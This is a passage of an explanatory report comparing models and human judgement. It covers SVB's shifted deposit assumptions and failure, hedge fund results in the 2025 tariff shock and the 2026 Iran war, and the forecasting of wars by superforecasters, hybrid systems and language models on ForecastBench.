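The table shows an invented bank with assets of 100, deposits of 90 and an EVE of 10. The assets have a duration of 3.6 years, and interest rates rise by two percentage points.

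| Assumed duration of deposits | Fall in value of assets | Fall in value of deposits | EVE afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 7.2 | 4.5 | 7.3, down 27% |
| 3.75 years | 7.2 | 6.75 | 9.55, down 4.5% |
| 0 years, because everyone leaves | 7.2 | 0 | 2.8, down 72% |

The bank owns the same bonds in every row, but assuming that depositors will stay 15 months longer removes most of the risk from the calculation.

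SVB's managers made a change of this kind. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review, SVB had been breaching its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, and the measured risk fell. The Washington Post (2023) reported that a two-percentage-point rise in interest rates would have cut a measure of future cash flows, apparently EVE, by more than 27% before the change and by less than 5% after it.

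The bank had some support for the new assumption. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* mentions a consultant's study and an analysis by SVB's staff, and a former employee told the Post that historical data on deposits backed the change. But the Fed considered the assumption poorly supported. Most of the deposits had arrived too recently for anyone to know how long they would stay, and customers have more reason to move their money when interest rates rise fast. The change relied on the assumption Lucas had warned about, that people would keep behaving as they had when conditions were different.

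The managers also knew that their customers were start-ups that spend their deposits between rounds of fundraising, and by the second quarter of 2022 those customers were drawing down their balances. An adjustment based on this knowledge would have shortened the assumed duration of the deposits and made the warning more severe.

SVB's managers were more worried about falling interest rates, which would have reduced the bank's income. From March 2022 the bank sold the hedges that protected its income against rising rates, and by July it had none left. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns and took no account of risk. The new deposit assumption brought the bank's economic value of equity (EVE) back within its limits only briefly, because interest rates kept rising and customers moved money into accounts that paid interest.

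SVB did something similar with its liquidity stress test, which estimates whether a bank could meet withdrawals in a crisis. At the end of August 2022, the test showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion over 30 days. In October, managers changed two assumptions, about lending commitments and payments within the day, which together cut the cash requirement by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish why, but wrote that changing assumptions is not an appropriate way to get back within a limit.

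### Two days in March 2023

Outsiders could have known about much of the danger. SVB published its losses on bonds, and the number of investors betting against its shares had grown since April 2022. But on 1 March 2023, 23 of the 24 analysts who followed the bank still rated its shares a "buy" or a "hold", and its credit ratings had not changed for years. SVB's annual report of 24 February left out economic value of equity (EVE) without explanation, and Bloomberg Law noted that the auditor, KPMG, did not comment on the omission.

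On Wednesday 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from investors. On the same day Silvergate, a smaller bank, said it would close. SVB's large depositors took the announcement as a sign of distress. They withdrew more than $40 billion on Thursday, and the bank expected to lose over $100 billion more on Friday, together about 85% of its deposits. Regulators closed SVB on Friday morning.

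For comparison, the Federal Reserve cites estimates that Wachovia lost about $10 billion in deposits over 8 days in 2008 and Washington Mutual $19 billion over 16 days. SVB's outflow on the Thursday was more than thirty times the daily average at either bank. A model fitted to earlier bank runs would have had no similar case in its data.

The losses on SVB's bonds had built up over a year, but market sentiment changed within two days. If depositors stayed, the bank could hold its bonds until they matured and recover their face value. If they left, it had to sell the bonds at a loss, and the last depositors to leave might not get all their money back. Once a depositor expected others to leave, leaving quickly was the sensible choice. The bottom row of the table shows the difference this makes when interest rates rise by only two percentage points, whereas they had actually risen by nearly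 five.

According to the 2023 review, social media had fuelled the run. A second review, by the consulting firm Starling, contradicts this. Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, announced its first results on 18 September in *initial findings from independent review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2026). The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 96% of social media discussion of the run appeared after the bank's failure had become inevitable. Private messages and phone calls among a small circle of investors could still have fuelled the run, but a bank watching public posts for signs of panic would have seen most of them too late.

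### Who checked the people

A former employee told The Washington Post that SVB's chief financial officer, Dan Beck, had pushed for the change to the deposit assumption. The committee that managed interest-rate risk approved it, and several mid-level officials were uncomfortable. The bank's risk group was supposed to scrutinise the change, but in the Fed's view it worked alongside the business and offered little challenge. The chief risk officer left in April 2022, the month of the change, and the bank did not find a replacement until December. Internal auditors had criticised the interest-rate models since 2020 but lacked the standing to get them fixed. A committee of the board heard about the EVE breaches, but the Fed found no evidence that the full board did.

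Starling's interviews with 16 employees of the San Francisco Fed, which dealt with SVB directly, suggest that SVB's risk staff may not have been up to the job. In McMurray's *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?*, one of those employees says the bank had "inadequate talent or expertise" in the teams meant to check its compliance.

SVB discussed the longer duration with Fed supervisors in January 2022, before the change took effect. The longer duration did not match the bank's actual experience with deposits, but the supervisors recorded no concern. They had considered a full examination of interest-rate risk for 2022 but put it off until the third quarter of 2023.

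The table sets this beside the checks on overlays in the euro area.

| | Overlays at euro-area banks | SVB's deposit assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Who led the change | Often the risk department | The chief financial officer, by one account |
| Effect when made | Usually a larger provision and a lower profit | Less measured risk, with the same bonds |
| Check inside the bank | At 44% of banks, no clear division of tasks and little or no role for finance and business staff | Committee approval, with little challenge from risk staff |
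| Check by supervisors | The ECB questioned 51 banks, sent each its findings and returned a year later | The Fed heard about the change in advance and postponed a full examination |

European banks' internal checks were not so different from SVB's. The ECB rated governance as satisfactory at only 30 of the banks it surveyed, and many of the others left overlays to the risk department with little review. European banks made fewer dangerous changes of this kind partly because adding an overlay reduces their profit. Releasing an overlay is more like what SVB did, because the bank looks healthier as soon as managers decide that a risk has gone. A bank could reasonably ask for stronger evidence before releasing an overlay than before increasing one.

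The ECB also had the advantage of comparing many banks at once. If most lenders provide for an energy shock and one with similar borrowers does not, the exception stands out. SVB was hard to compare with other banks. Its share of uninsured deposits was more than double the average for large American banks, and supervisors had already told it in November 2021 that its stress test relied on unsuitable peer comparisons.

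In the autumn of 2022, SVB's model predicted that rising interest rates would increase its interest income, but that income was falling. Supervisors noticed this in November and told the bank that its simulations were unreliable. SVB did not backtest its interest-rate models. If it had regularly compared its assumption about deposits with actual withdrawals, it could have found the problem months earlier.

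The Fed's two reviews give different reasons for the supervisors' delay. The 2023 review blamed looser rules after 2018, pressure from above to go easier on banks, and a habit of waiting for more evidence. The Starling review found that supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), it blamed unclear authority and staff who were afraid to act unless they were certain, and found that the 2018 changes were not at fault.

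Both reviews have been criticized. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* now describes the 2023 review as rushed, internal and limited in scope. In a June letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), senators objected that Starling appeared to have close links to Randal Quarles, who had led the loosening of the rules. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) notes that Starling's first report mainly assesses three earlier government reviews.

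The reviews agree that supervisors saw important problems and acted too slowly. Supervisors cited 54 matters at SVB before it failed, according to a speech summarised in EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026), but never ordered the bank to change its bond holdings.

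## Hedge funds in the 2025 tariff shock and the 2026 Iran war

Unlike Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, who took two days, investors in shares, bonds and oil can change their minds in minutes. Hedge funds, which are private funds that can borrow heavily and bet on falling as well as rising prices, try to profit from the price moves that follow. Systematic funds use rules or models to choose trades, and discretionary funds rely on people. Both kinds traded through the tariff shock of April 2025 and the first full month of the Iran war in March 2026, which allows a rough comparison of models and people when the data don't yet reflect the news.

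### How a trend-following rule works

Many systematic funds follow trends. They buy what has risen over a past window, bet against what has fallen, and hold less when prices swing more. A simple version of the rule for one market is

$$\text{position} = \operatorname{sign}\left(\frac{P_t}{P_{t-k}} - 1\right) \times \frac{\text{target volatility}}{\text{recent volatility}}$$

where P with the subscript t is today's price, P with the subscript t − k is the price k days ago, and volatility is the usual size of the price swings over a year. The sign is +1 after a rise and −1 after a fall. A fund with a target of 10% puts all its capital into a rising market whose volatility is 10%, and half its capital into one whose volatility is 20%.

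Suppose a share index has risen 10% over the window, from 100 to 110, when a war breaks out. It then falls 8% in a week, to 101.2. The index is still above 100, so the rule signals "buy". Only a fall of more than 9.1% would change the signal to "sell". This assumes that the price at the start of the window stays near 100 as the window moves forward. If the week's sharp moves double the measured volatility, the fund sells half its shares despite the "buy" signal. It would do the same after a week of equally sharp gains, so the sale is not a response to the war.

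A shorter window would let the fund change direction sooner, but the fund would also react to more false alarms. When a market falls sharply and bounces back, a fast rule can sell near the bottom and buy again at a higher price. UBS's *UGA HF bulletin May 2025* (2025) reports that slower trend followers did better that month because they had not yet switched out of positions that then recovered. The people who choose the window therefore have to guess how long the next shock will last.

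The rule uses only prices, which move when other investors trade. Some context therefore reaches the fund late and indirectly, through the trades of people who know it.

### Opposite results in the two shocks

HFR, a Chicago firm that tracks hedge funds, publishes average returns for systematic diversified funds, where individuals have little or no influence over the positions, and for discretionary thematic funds, where individuals make the decisions. The figures below come from HFR's *Equity Hedge Gains, Macro Falls Through Historic April Volatility Surge* (2025) and *Equity Hedge Funds Post Largest Decline in Six Years* (2026), with one later revision that UBS published.

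| Month | Systematic diversified | Discretionary thematic |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | −4.0%, later revised to −4.3% | +1.4% |
| March 2026 | −1.4% | −5.1% |

The March figure for systematic funds may overstate their loss. HFR's *Investor Inflows Drive Global Hedge Fund Industry Capital to New Record* (2026) puts the group's first-quarter gain at 7.0%, up from a first estimate of 6.0%. If the whole revision applied to March, that month's loss would shrink to about 0.5%. Some of it probably applies to earlier months, because UBS's *UGA HF bulletin April 2026* (2026) still listed a March loss of 1.42%.

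People therefore beat the models by more than 5 percentage points in the first shock and trailed them by almost 4 in the second. The second gap was 2 points on another set of HFR indices, reported in *Hedge Funds Hit by March Volatility* (Lambert, 2026), with discretionary funds losing 4.3% and systematic funds 2.3%.

### A bet on lower interest rates

The discretionary funds' opposite results came largely from the same kind of bet. According to UBS's *UGA HF bulletin April 2025* (2025), they made most of their money that month from bets that interest rates and the dollar would fall. Investors feared that tariffs would cause a recession, and the yield on two-year US government bonds fell from 3.89% to 3.61%. The euro rose 4.7% against the dollar.

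In March 2026 many discretionary funds were again betting on lower rates, this time mainly in Britain and the euro area. That was a reasonable bet in February, when inflation was falling. Then Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil, and American crude rose by 51.6% in a month. Investors began to expect higher rates, and the two-year US yield rose from 3.38% to 3.79%. UBS's *UGA HF bulletin March 2026* (2026) puts the average loss at just over 6% for discretionary funds that trade mainly in rich countries' markets. Many of these funds held the same positions, which made the price moves more extreme.

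Managers' results in April 2025 and March 2026 seem to have depended more on what they already held when the news arrived than on how well they understood it. If they had profited in April 2025 because they understood the news better than a model could, the same skill should have helped them in March 2026.

Some managers made a mistake that a model fitted to past crises would also make. Early in March, some emerging-market funds bet on lower rates in rich countries as protection, because government bonds usually gain when investors are frightened. This time the shock raised inflation, bond prices fell, and the bets lost money.

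Trend followers lost money in April 2025 because share prices plunged and recovered within the month, the dollar fell, and crude oil, which some of them held, dropped 18%. In March 2026 their shares, bonds and bets against the dollar all lost money, but they also held oil. HedgeNordic's *Mixed March for Managed Futures* reports that two Nordic funds that do not trade commodities, Mandatum Managed Futures and SEB Asset Selection, lost money on shares and bonds, while three trend followers made a profit, mainly from energy.

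Funds that follow a trend rule buy oil only after its price has risen, and part of the earlier rise may have come from traders who expected a war. If so, the funds profited from those traders' knowledge of the context without having it themselves.

### When a shock becomes a trend

By about 11 March 2026, systematic funds had lost nearly 4% for the month, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan says hedge funds hit by worst drawdown since April*. If that figure is comparable with the full-month figure, they recovered more than half the loss by the end of March. During March, trend followers mostly switched from holding bonds to betting against them, bought more energy and cut their holdings of shares.

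These new positions paid off when the effects of the war lasted. CNA's *Hedge funds struggle for September gains as rate, AI swings bite* reports that oil prices and bond yields were still rising in September, and that an index of trend-following funds gained more than 4%, mostly from energy and bets against bonds. The funds no longer needed anyone to tell them about the war, because months of prices already reflected it.

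In the 2025 tariff shock, announcements and pauses pushed prices one way and then the other, and systematic funds' trading rules kept switching too late. Over the first four months of 2025, systematic funds lost 6.9% while discretionary funds gained 6.7%, according to Lambert (2025), in *Macro Suffers as Hedge Funds Survive April Chaos*. By December, Mannix (2025), in *Trend followers search for answers after a year to forget*, was reporting new ideas for making trend following less vulnerable to reversals. Over the first four months of 2026, which included the start of the Iran war, systematic funds gained nearly 10%.

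People should therefore have the best chance of beating a trend rule when a shock is likely to reverse quickly and they can tell that it will. Central banks needed the same judgement for their intercept corrections, and it is just as hard here. JPMorgan strategists quoted in a Reuters column on Zawya thought that many macro funds, which bet on economy-wide changes, had gained little from the April 2025 rebound because they stayed cautious for too long.

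### The spread within each group

In March 2026, returns differed far more among funds of the same kind than between the two averages. Caxton's $9 billion macro fund had lost 15% by 20 March, according to City AM's *Caxton extends losses as Iran war slams markets*. Brevan Howard's main fund lost 6.6%, its worst month in more than 20 years, and Said Haidar's Jupiter fund lost about 12% (Hedgeweek, 2026). But the Andurand Commodities Discretionary Enhanced fund, where people also choose the trades, gained 30.6%, according to The Business Times' *Hedge funds walloped by a month of turmoil sparked by war*.

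Returns also varied widely among systematic funds. Lynx Systematic Macro gained nearly 15%, while the trend followers that UBS tracks lost between 3% and 8%. The discretionary average above may not reflect Andurand's success, because HFR has a separate index for commodity funds.

According to UBS, some of the better discretionary managers had expected higher interest rates or held oil and options as protection, while others had taken less risk before the war or cut their positions quickly once it began. Commodity traders had entered March with smaller positions after two volatile months, so most had room to buy when prices moved. In China, Honghu Investment Management told investors it had taken precautions in February, and its more active strategy gained more than 3% (its more balanced fund lost almost 3%), according to The Business Times' *Macro hedge funds hammered in China as Bridgewater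 loses 5.6%*.

The managers with the worst losses tended to act late. They first sold shares, currencies and commodities that mattered less to them, and kept their favourite bets on interest rates until the extreme moves of late March. The drug company's forecasters similarly stuck to their view after a big mistake. Cutting their favourite bets late also left these managers with small positions just before a ceasefire. Hedge funds as a whole gained 4.8% in April, their best month since November 2020 (HFR, 2026).

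### Why two averages are not an experiment

Each hedge fund firm chose whether to rely on people or models, whereas the car-parts chain chose at random which stores would follow its software. The firms also chose their markets, borrowing and investors, and any of these could explain the result. For example, if systematic funds happen to trade more oil, an oil shock will make models look good even if the models add nothing.

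The two groups also take different amounts of risk. Between 1996 and 2014, after removing the effects of general market moves, the volatility of returns was 10.9% a year for systematic macro funds and 5.1% for discretionary ones, or about 3.1% and 1.5% a month. The systematic funds' loss in April 2025 was 1.3 times their monthly volatility, which is fairly ordinary for a bad month, while the discretionary funds' loss in March 2026 was 3.5 times theirs. The older volatilities may no longer apply, but comparing the raw percentages makes the two losses look more alike than they were.

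Finally, there are only two shocks, and hundreds of funds holding similar positions do not provide hundreds of independent results. The ranking also changes in calmer months. In January 2026, before the war, discretionary and systematic funds both gained about 5%, and in May discretionary funds gained 1.2% while systematic funds lost 0.5% (HFR, 2026).

### Two decades of returns

Over longer periods, the two kinds of fund have performed about equally well for the risk they took. Harvey, Rattray and colleagues (*Man vs. Machine*, 2017) compared over 9,000 hedge funds from 1996 to 2014. They classed a fund as systematic if its description contained words such as "algorithm", "model" or "statistical". They removed the part of each fund's return that an investor could have earned from well-known sources, such as holding shares or bonds.

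The table shows average yearly returns above short-term interest rates, after fees. The last column divides the adjusted return by its volatility, so a higher number means more return per unit of risk.

| Funds | Return | Adjusted return | Adjusted return per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro, systematic | 5.0% | 4.9% | 0.44 |
| Macro, discretionary | 2.9% | 1.6% | 0.31 |
| Shares, systematic | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.35 |
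| Shares, discretionary | 4.1% | 1.2% | 0.25 |

The largest gap, between the adjusted returns of the two macro groups, falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It may also be partly due to the researchers' decision not to count simple trend following as a well-known source of return, since few people had documented it in 1996. Any profit from a basic trend rule therefore counts towards the systematic funds' adjusted return. All four authors had worked for or advised Man Group, which runs large systematic funds.

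As in March 2026, funds differed much more within each group than between groups. Within a group, the average yearly return of a fund at the 75th percentile was 5.5 to 7.7 percentage points higher than that of a fund at the 25th percentile.

*Classifying Hedge Fund Strategies with Large Language Models* (Chuang and Kuan, 2025) covers 1994 to 2015 and sorts funds with a language model instead of a list of words. Average returns before adjustment were nearly the same for both groups. After adjustment, systematic funds did better in all four share-trading styles examined. Both studies stop a decade before the tariff shock, and neither separately measures how funds perform when conditions suddenly change.

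Simona Abis studied that question in American mutual funds that invest in shares. Abis argues that models can process more information than people but adapt less easily. The study found that quantitative funds concentrate on picking shares in all conditions, while discretionary managers pay more attention to the overall economy in recessions, when quantitative funds do relatively worse. Quantitative funds also tend to crowd into the same trades. The study is better evidence for human flexibility than one good month in April 2025, but recessions last for months, so managers have far more time to adapt to them than to a war that starts overnight.

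### August 2007 and when to halt a model

Crowding can cause large losses even when nothing has happened in the wider economy. In the week of 6 August 2007, many funds that picked shares with models lost heavily without any obvious news to explain it. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple model of this type that buys shares that have recently done badly and bets against those that have done well. It lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday.

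Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere. Other funds held similar shares because they used similar models. The first sales caused losses at these funds, so some of them sold too.

A manager watching the losses had to decide whether to stop the model. The table adds up a fund's simulated daily returns for each time it could have closed all its positions and stayed out for the rest of the week.

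| Positions closed | Result for the week |
|---|---|
| Tuesday evening | −1.2% |
| Wednesday evening | −4.0% |
| Thursday evening | −6.9% |
| Not at all | −0.9% |

Even a manager who stopped the model after the first bad day did slightly worse than one who left it running, and those who stopped it on Wednesday or Thursday did much worse. But a fund with eight dollars of shares for every dollar of its investors' money would have lost about 55% of that money by Thursday evening. Its lenders might well have forced it to sell before Friday, so it could not count on being able to wait for the rebound.

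The useful context here was why the funds lost money. Prices should recover after forced sales by other funds end, but they may not if a war or a new law has changed what the shares are worth. A model gets the same falling prices as input in both cases, while a person can at least check the news. In early October 2025, systematic funds lost money every day while the main American share indices reached record highs. Finance News Network's *Systematic Hedge Funds Face October Losses* quotes an investment manager who recognised this as a textbook case of funds closing the same trades at once. Knowing the cause still does not tell a manager when the selling will stop.

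### The reversals of AI-related trades

Discretionary funds also crowded into the same shares in 2026. By June, 47% of hedge funds' holdings were exposed to artificial intelligence. Funds sold about $23 billion of technology shares in July and about $20 billion more over two weeks in October, according to NDTV Profit's *Hedge Funds Are Reversing Their AI Bets*. On 22 October, a set of shares that hedge funds favoured fell 4.2%, its largest one-day drop since 2011. Chip shares fell 15.6% that month, while the S&P 500 fell less than 1%.

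Market sentiment caused much of the fall. Investors had started to doubt whether AI companies would earn enough to justify their spending on chips and data centres. Some of the doubt had a measurable basis in the disappointing results of several technology companies. But a few poor quarters are weak evidence of profits many years ahead, so much of the fall reflected a change in investors' beliefs about the distant future.

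Banks that lend to hedge funds report on their clients' combined positions, so managers could see that the trade was crowded, but not when sentiment would change. A model could also use these position figures, so knowing them gives people no lasting advantage.

Marshall Wace runs one strategy, Eureka, with a team of managers and another, Tops, with models. Eureka lost 5.4% in October, while Tops lost 3.6%, according to newmoney's *Hedge funds* (2026). Over the first ten months of the year, however, Eureka gained 5.3% and Tops gained 1.3%. Comparing two strategies from the same firm removes some differences, but these two still held different shares and took different risks.

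Loss limits, rather than new judgements about AI, drove many of October's sales. Multi-strategy funds, which divide their money among separate teams of traders, set these limits strictly. Hindustan Times' *Lessons from a miserable month for hedge funds* reports that many make a team start selling once it has lost 5% of its capital, and may close the team after a loss of 7.5%. A team with four dollars of positions for each dollar of capital reaches the first limit when its positions lose 1.25%. If its sales push prices down, other teams with the same shares reach their limits too.

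The limits did reduce some later losses. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4%, its largest drop since March 2020, according to cash.ch's *Marktchaos* (2026). By then many funds had sold so much that they had little left to sell. Technology funds still lost more than 4% that day, leaving their return for the year at roughly zero, down from about 24% in June, according to Dagens PS's *Hedgefonderna blöder efter börsraset* (2026). Selling in October therefore helped the funds that did it, unlike selling midweek in August 2007, when prices recovered within days.

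Sources disagree on whether the selling also made the fall worse. Goldman Sachs thinks it contributed to the turmoil, while Hindustan Times says hedge funds were not to blame for the November fall, because they sold little that day. Both could be right if the October sales had already frightened other investors.

### The checks that systematic firms keep

Systematic firms still depend on people, but mostly before trading starts. People choose a model's markets and borrowing limit, test it on past data, and approve new versions before they trade real money. After that, they usually leave individual trades alone. They watch for faulty data and for losses or positions that exceed the limits, and senior staff can reduce the model's positions or stop it.

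The choice of markets had the clearest effect in March 2026. Funds that traded commodities had a chance to profit from oil, while those that did not had nothing to offset their losses on shares and bonds. People could have decided to include commodities years earlier, without foreseeing the war, as long as they accepted that some future shock might hurt shares and bonds together.

Evidence on risk limits is mixed, as 2007 and 2026 show, but a limit can be worth having even if it usually costs money. Its main purpose is to keep the firm in business after a loss that did not appear in any backtest. Setting the limit in advance also stops a manager from holding a favourite position in the hope that it will recover.

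Much less is known about sign-off and occasional overrides by senior staff. Firms rarely publish what the model would have earned without intervention. They could calculate this the way manufacturers calculate forecast value added, by recording the trades the model would have made on its own and comparing the profits. A firm that halts its model once every few years would still need decades to learn whether its halts help.

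Studies of funds that combine automation with human judgment disagree. In one, described by Such Science, hedge funds with medium levels of both automation and human involvement did worst of four groups, and funds that used machine learning with little human involvement did best. Hu, Rohrer and Zhang (2025), in *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance*, found that mutual fund managers who could combine machine learning with human expertise performed well over long periods and in different market conditions.

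The two results may differ because "mixing" can mean using a model's forecast as one input among many or cancelling trades that look wrong, which are very different jobs. The studies also cover different kinds of fund, and managers who are good at combining methods may simply be good managers. After 18 months, the head of Engineers Gate, a mainly quantitative firm, closed most of a team that combined models with traditional company research, because its results were not good enough. That period included the AI reversals of 2026, so the team may have had a poor method or just bad luck.

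## Forecasting wars and political events

A fund manager who expected the Iran war could have bought oil weeks before a trend-following rule triggered a purchase. Likewise, banks and planners can prepare for a shock that isn't yet in the data only if someone predicts it. Researchers have scored experts' political forecasts since the 1980s and run large forecasting tournaments since 2011, so there is good evidence on how well people predict such events and whether models do better.

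### What a conflict model learns

Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run ViEWS (the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System), a public conflict model. It resembles the retail chain's sales model, except that each row is a country in a given month and the outcome is later violence. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) describes 123 inputs that the ViEWS team gave to entrants in a forecasting contest. The monthly data run from January 1990 to June 2024 and cover past conflict, politics, the economy, population and the environment. ViEWS combines the forecasts of several models. The version that Hegre, Jansen and colleagues (2022) describe gives the probability of armed conflict in each of the next 36 months, for whole countries and for small areas within them.

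Recent violence is the most useful input, because most wars that are under way this month will still be under way next month. According to *The geometry of conflict* (2026), the ViEWS map of expected deaths for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023 looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's map. ViEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid squares, but only 7 squares had that many. A rival method, ShapeFinder, predicted 8 such squares.

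New wars are much harder to predict. Suppose one begins in one out of every 500 country-months of peace, and weak institutions and a poor economy make it five times as likely. The model then gives a fragile but peaceful country a 1% risk for next month, while a country that was fighting last month might get 90%. The 1% may be a good estimate, but it is too low to justify evacuating an embassy. Figures on institutions and income barely change in the weeks before an invasion, so they can't raise the estimate from 1% to 50%. Reports of troops gathering at a border might, if someone turned them into an input and there were enough past cases to learn from.

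Hegre (2020) found that early ViEWS forecasts overestimated the risk that conflicts would continue and underestimated the risk in countries that had been peaceful. For example, the forecast risk stayed high for Sudan in 2017 and 2018, and was low for Eritrea before conflict occurred there. Both errors would be expected from a model that relies heavily on the recent past.

ViEWS seems to have given no forecast for Ukraine before February 2022. The report by Hegre and colleagues, dated 14 January 2022, still describes it as a system for Africa and the Middle East. A similar model covering Ukraine would probably have missed the invasion, but a yes-or-no forecast could have hidden the miss. Ukraine had been fighting Russian-backed forces in the east since 2014, so "conflict next month" would have been a safe and correct prediction. *Forecasting fatalities* (ViEWS, May 2022) presented a new model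 that predicts the number of deaths. For that model, predicting a few dozen deaths in a month when thousands die is a huge error.

For 2026, the system projected the most battle deaths in Ukraine (about 28,300), Palestine/Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria, according to PRIO. All of them already had serious fighting. Iran was not among the five, though a list of expected deaths doesn't show what probability the model gave to a new war there.

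### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 35% can't simply be right or wrong, so forecasting tournaments usually use the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast and what happened:

$$B = \sum_{i} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here p is the probability given to each possible outcome, and o is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 2. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

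On 12 December 2021, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 35% probability that Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022, according to Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict*. Russia invaded, so that forecast scores

$$(0.35 - 1)^2 + (0.65 - 0)^2 = 0.845,$$

which is worse than a coin toss. By 22 February they gave 89%, which scores 0.024. Tournaments often average the score over every day a question is open, so it pays to be right early. (Some researchers count only the "yes" term, which halves all these numbers.)

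The score also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.42 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.60 by claiming to be certain. A single event is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, because things with a 13% chance do happen. Tournaments therefore need hundreds of questions.

### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, an American agency that funds research for the intelligence services, started a four-year tournament in 2011. University teams forecast hundreds of political and economic events, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers. It randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, and briefly trained some of them in probability. Each year it moved the most accurate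 2% into teams of their own and called them superforecasters.

To combine the forecasts, the project gave more weight to recent ones and to forecasters with good records. It then moved the average towards 0% or 100%, because averaging forecasts from people who each have only part of the relevant information tends to give a result too close to 50%.

Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams. Training and teamwork both improved accuracy. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found in a 2015 paper that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

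Some people consistently forecast political events well, but in tournaments the organisers write the questions for them. A company worried about missed context also needs someone to think of the questions, such as whether a particular strait might close, and tournaments don't measure that ability.

### Giving forecasters a model

IARPA's next tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, tested whether people forecast better with help from models. In *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) report on a trial with 398 questions that ran from April to November 2019. On their platform, 547 people recruited online saw past data alone, past data with a statistical model's forecast, or both with the option to change the model. The organisers ran a control group of 538 people on a different website, with no charts or model forecasts.

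The best hybrid method scored 0.3065 and the best control method 0.3398 (lower is better), an improvement of about 10%, matching IARPA's figure. But much of the gain came from handling human forecasts better. Applying the researchers' way of combining forecasts to the control group's answers closed 31% of the gap. Pooling the human forecasts from both groups closed 97%, and adding the model forecasts at the end closed the remaining 3%.

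That understates the models' contribution, because many people in the pool had already seen a model's forecast. On questions where the strongest model was available, group forecasts were 6% better when people had seen model forecasts. Including the models' own forecasts in the combined forecast improved it by another 2% to 3%. None of these effects was statistically significant on its own.

Seeing a model's forecast helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. People who could change the model rarely did so, and they did not do well on the questions with data.

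The models beat the average person but not the best combination of people. The models and the people did badly on different questions, so combining their forecasts helped. Suppose a person gives an event a 90% chance, a model gives it 30%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.02 and 0.98 (lower is better), which average 0.50, while the averaged forecast of 60% scores 0.32. Averaging loses some accuracy when one source is right but avoids terrible forecasts.

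Benjamin and colleagues looked for features of a question that would show in advance whether to trust the human or the machine forecast, and found no clear ones. Late in the trial, a model trained to spot machine forecasts that would beat the best combination of human forecasts did only slightly better than chance. This is discouraging for companies that hope to send the "broken leg" cases to people and leave the rest to a model. However, the organisers banned manual tuning and introduced new data sources at a few hours' notice, so a company with a stable set of forecasts might find clearer patterns.

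### Language models catch up with the experts

The models in that trial mostly extrapolated from past figures. Language models can also read about a troop build-up, and they have improved quickly. The main comparison between language models and superforecasters is ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and counts of violent events, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

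In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters. AI systems had matched superforecasters on the data questions in May, and Cassi's system now ranked above them on the market questions, which more often need judgement about one-off events.

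In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts come from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But the institute had listed the same problem among its caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

A more important problem for missed context is that entrants, human and AI, could see an earlier market price for each market question. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries had done significantly worse than that price by 11 August. None clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

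ForecastBench also ran its own basic language models with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without it and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. The leading systems have tools that these basic models lacked, so they probably depend less on the price. But a market price already contains what traders know, much as an oil trend did for the funds that followed it, so a model that scores well on such questions might not have spotted the danger without the traders.

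Contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time avoid comparing AI systems with old human forecasts. On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. On 1 December, Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

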